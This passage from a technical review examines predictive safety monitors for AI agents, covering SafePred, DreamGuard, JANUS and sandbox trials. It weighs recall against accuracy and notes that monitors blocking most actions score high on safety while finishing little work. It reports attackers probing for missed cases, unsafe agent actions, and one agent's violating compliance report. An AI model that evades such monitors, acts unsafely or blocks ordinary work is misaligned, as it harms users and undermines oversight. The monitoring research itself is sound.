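SafePred made the agent both safer and more useful, but it used nearly twice the tokens and took three times as long to run. The results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which SafePred was built to address. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carry long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already followed the policies in 93.2% of them, violating them in only three. SafePred eliminated these violations. A general safety prompt did too, but with it the agent completed almost no tasks.

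### Recall in place of soundness

A sound abstraction covers a stated set of concrete states and has a step for everything the system can do from them. SafePred's prediction is text describing one likely future. Nobody has stated which files, services and events the prediction covers, so there is no simulation relation to check. An outcome missing from the text may still be possible. In the clean-up example, "file B will be in the temporary folder" is a correct prediction that leaves out the nightly job.

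*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the permitted actions as those with zero probability of leading to an unsafe state, much like the safe set from supervisory control. But the deployed monitor relies on a trained language model to guess which actions qualify. The paper's proposition that a safe action always exists outside the unsafe states is also false. A state counts as unsafe only if harm has occurred or every action is certain to lead to an unsafe state. If every action has a 50% chance of causing harm, the state doesn't count as unsafe, yet no action is permitted there.

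The closest measurable counterpart of soundness is recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. A missed risk corresponds to a step missing from the simplified world model, and a false alarm to a spurious counterexample. Recall is much weaker than soundness because it is an average over test cases, and an attacker can look for the cases the predictor misses.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for recall, the share of risky actions a predictor catches. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95% accurate. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps in recorded WASP runs correctly and flagged 4.5% of the safe ones, but they don't report recall. Given these figures, recall would be about 47% if a tenth of the steps were unsafe and about 71% if a fifth were.

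*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafePred flagged 37.0%, 33.5%, 37.5% and 14.7% of unsafe runs on four other benchmarks. These figures may understate what SafePred can do, because the researchers were comparing it with their own monitor and ran it on tool-call records instead of the computer screens it was designed for. Even so, the figures are far below what the 99% compliance on OS-Harm might suggest.

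DreamGuard's predictor is a small network that updates a summary of the run as it proceeds. It caught 96.3% of unsafe runs on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 74% to 77% on the other three benchmarks. Lin and colleagues calibrated its thresholds on safe runs, which limits false alarms on similar runs but does not limit misses. Limiting misses would require calibrating on known violations, as Ray's method does.

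### Advice and blocking compared

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated the effect of the predictions from the rest of the monitor. They compared three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts under the environment's ordinary restrictions.
- **Advice.** The agent can request a prediction, and it decides what to do with the answer.
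- **Blocking.** The monitor checks each eligible action, returns risky ones to the agent and checks every revision.

Four language models served as the agent, and in the main comparison each also made its own predictions. One environment has office-style workflows with rules on tools, data and disclosure, and the other has simulated household tasks. Each cell lists the results for no prediction, advice and blocking, in that order. Workflow scores run from 0 to 100.

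| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

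Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents on the workflows, though completion fell noticeably for two of them. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. Advice had no consistent effect in either environment.

Some of the differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the household tasks, yet its share of safe completions was 5.5 points lower in the advice setting, so either chance or the offer of the tool can shift the results by that much. On the workflows, Qwen's three separate baselines without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points there is weak evidence.

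On the workflows, blocking used 6.31 times as many tokens per task as running without prediction (about 850,000 compared with 135,000). On the household tasks, it used 3.15 times as many.

On the workflows, agents requested advice in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next proposal, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. Sometimes an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of its existing plan. One filed a compliance report on that basis, and the evaluation recorded a violation of an access rule.

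Blocking can fail too. In one household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the pour and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed the pour again, the predictor's output mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The pour went ahead and failed the safety check.

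*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that even perfect predictions may not help an agent that must decide when to use them. In four game and robot tasks, agents could first try an action in an exact copy of the environment. Most models did worse on average with this option, and some hardly used it.

### Prediction further ahead

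To test the predictions alone, Zhao and colleagues gave seven predictors the beginnings of recorded runs. Each had to predict whether the proposed action, or a specific later one, would break a rule. The test covered up to six actions on the workflows and three on the household tasks. Some predictors judged the later action directly, while others first predicted the steps in between.

Models often had high accuracy but low recall, because most actions were harmless. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. But recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, when it judged later actions directly. Access to the full rules of the task could improve recall.

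This test is partly harder than a monitor's job. The correct answer depends on what the recorded agent did next, so the predictor has to guess the agent's choices as well as the environment's responses. A monitor that checks every action can wait to see what the agent proposes next. It still needs to look ahead when an action could lead to a state where blocking later actions won't prevent harm, such as when a nightly job will delete a file. Low recall on those cases would be serious, but the reported scores don't separate them from the rest.

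### High safety scores from reversed predictions

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions before the monitor used them. The most drastic version, full inversion, turned predicted risks into clean results and vice versa. The table gives the workflow scores for safety, then completion. In the last row, the monitor ran each action in a sandbox instead of predicting its result.

| Source of the monitor's verdict | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
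|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Genuine predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

When the monitor's predictions were inverted, all three agents got their highest safety scores but completed very little. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so a monitor with inverted predictions blocks most of them. The safety score only subtracts points for violations, and an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to commit one. A monitor can therefore score 90 on safety even with inverted predictions.

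A safety score is therefore informative only when reported with the task completion rate, or as part of a joint measure such as the share of tasks completed safely. With SafePred, the share of runs that were both compliant and successful rose on each of the two benchmarks. A stricter test would compare a predictor with a monitor that blocks the same share of actions at random.

Four milder alterations removed, garbled or replaced the explanation that the agent received. When irrelevant text replaced it, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion fell to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that safety gains don't depend on the content of the predictions. But in all four versions, the monitor still blocked actions based on the original verdict. The result shows that the explanation contributed little to Qwen's safety and helped it finish its tasks, but it doesn't show that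 the verdict was useless.

### Trying the action in a sandbox first

A monitor can also run the action in a sandbox copy of the current state and apply the safety checks to the observed result instead of a predicted one. If the copy behaves like the real environment, the sandbox accurately predicts one step. Gemini's safety score was clearly higher with the sandbox than with its own predictions, but Qwen and GLM scored about the same with either.

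None of the three agents reached a perfect score, so violations still occurred in the real runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking one action doesn't make the whole run safe, because the agent's later decisions may conflict with what the check revealed. The monitor checks later actions too, so some violations must also have come from unchecked actions or from harms the checks didn't cover.

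A single trial also shows only one possible result, whereas an over-approximation would include them all. A trial can miss delayed effects too. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a monitor that tries repairs on a replica of a group of online services. By default, the replica replays the last five minutes of measurements and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds, so it would miss a nightly job.

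The copy may also differ from the real system without anyone noticing. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports four such faults in its own sandbox. In one, the sandbox ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to select a few records returned the whole database. Another hid the behavior the study was meant to measure. No failing test revealed that fault, and the researchers found it only by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends comparing sandbox results with deployment results, and its list of common errors includes treating success in simulation as proof about deployment.

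Some environments, such as a bank or a human reviewer, cannot be copied. A language model can simulate them, and ordinary software can check part of its output. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a language model proposes the effects of an action. The software applies them to a copy of the recorded state and accepts them only if they fit the data format and cause no new constraint violations. This catches impossible states but not plausible mistakes. For example, a prediction that deleting folder A removes only A can pass the check even if A is a junction to B and the deletion would also remove B's contents.

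### The case for learned predictors

The main argument for learned predictors is that many harms depend on facts nobody would think to list. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up graphics software for a user and later, for a different task, plans to update the graphics driver to a version that no longer supports a component the first task needs. A formal monitor would need a predicate for that dependency before the agent started, while a language model can connect the two tasks from the record of the run.

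They also show that training can teach a monitor to use its forecasts. Their model summarizes what is likely to happen, then judges whether the run is safe. Training rewards summaries that match what happened next and summaries that lead to a correct judgment. Across four benchmarks, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.7% without a monitor to 7.1% with it. On AgentDojo, the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. When the forecasting step was removed, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks, so the forecasts seem to help here. This is better evidence that prediction helps than Zhao and colleagues found with general-purpose models.

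Better forecasts alone would not stop every attack. On three of the benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues gave the monitor the true continuation of the run instead of a forecast, and between 4.1% and 6.3% of attacks still succeeded. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to simulate text environments are reliable only where their training covers the relevant behavior, and that complex environments are harder. An attacker will look for behavior that the training did not cover.

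### Combining predictions with formal checks

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes having a language model write a world model that other software can check. When the agent enters an unfamiliar situation, the language model drafts a specification and a small program that describes how the environment behaves. A verification tool such as Storm checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model revises its draft, the agent acts on the result, and the process repeats with the agent's new observations.

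As in any refinement loop, a program that omits a danger can still pass. Delgrange therefore wants the system to keep estimating how much its model differs from reality, and to rely on the model only where that estimate is good. In his example, a delivery robot has learned the main corridor of a warehouse but has rarely used a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

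Delgrange's paper is a research agenda without experiments. He notes that current estimates of the model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. He also expects inconsistent programs, slow verification, and errors that grow as the model or the specification drifts.

*Soteria* (2026) combines formally verified planning with runtime enforcement. It checks tool calls against preconditions and ordering rules, which don't depend on a forecast of the action's consequences. For example, the agent must look up a reservation before canceling it.

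A designer can also combine a predictor with a formal monitor by letting the predictor only add refusals to the monitor's own. As with Gu and Zhu's refined monitor, extra refusals can't break a guarantee that something will never happen. They may leave the agent unable to finish its task, however, so it must still be able to stop and call a human.

Before deployment, a language model could also suggest possible results that the designer left out of the set K in Baheri and Wei's method, such as "deleting this folder also removes files elsewhere". Wrong suggestions would only loosen the bound.
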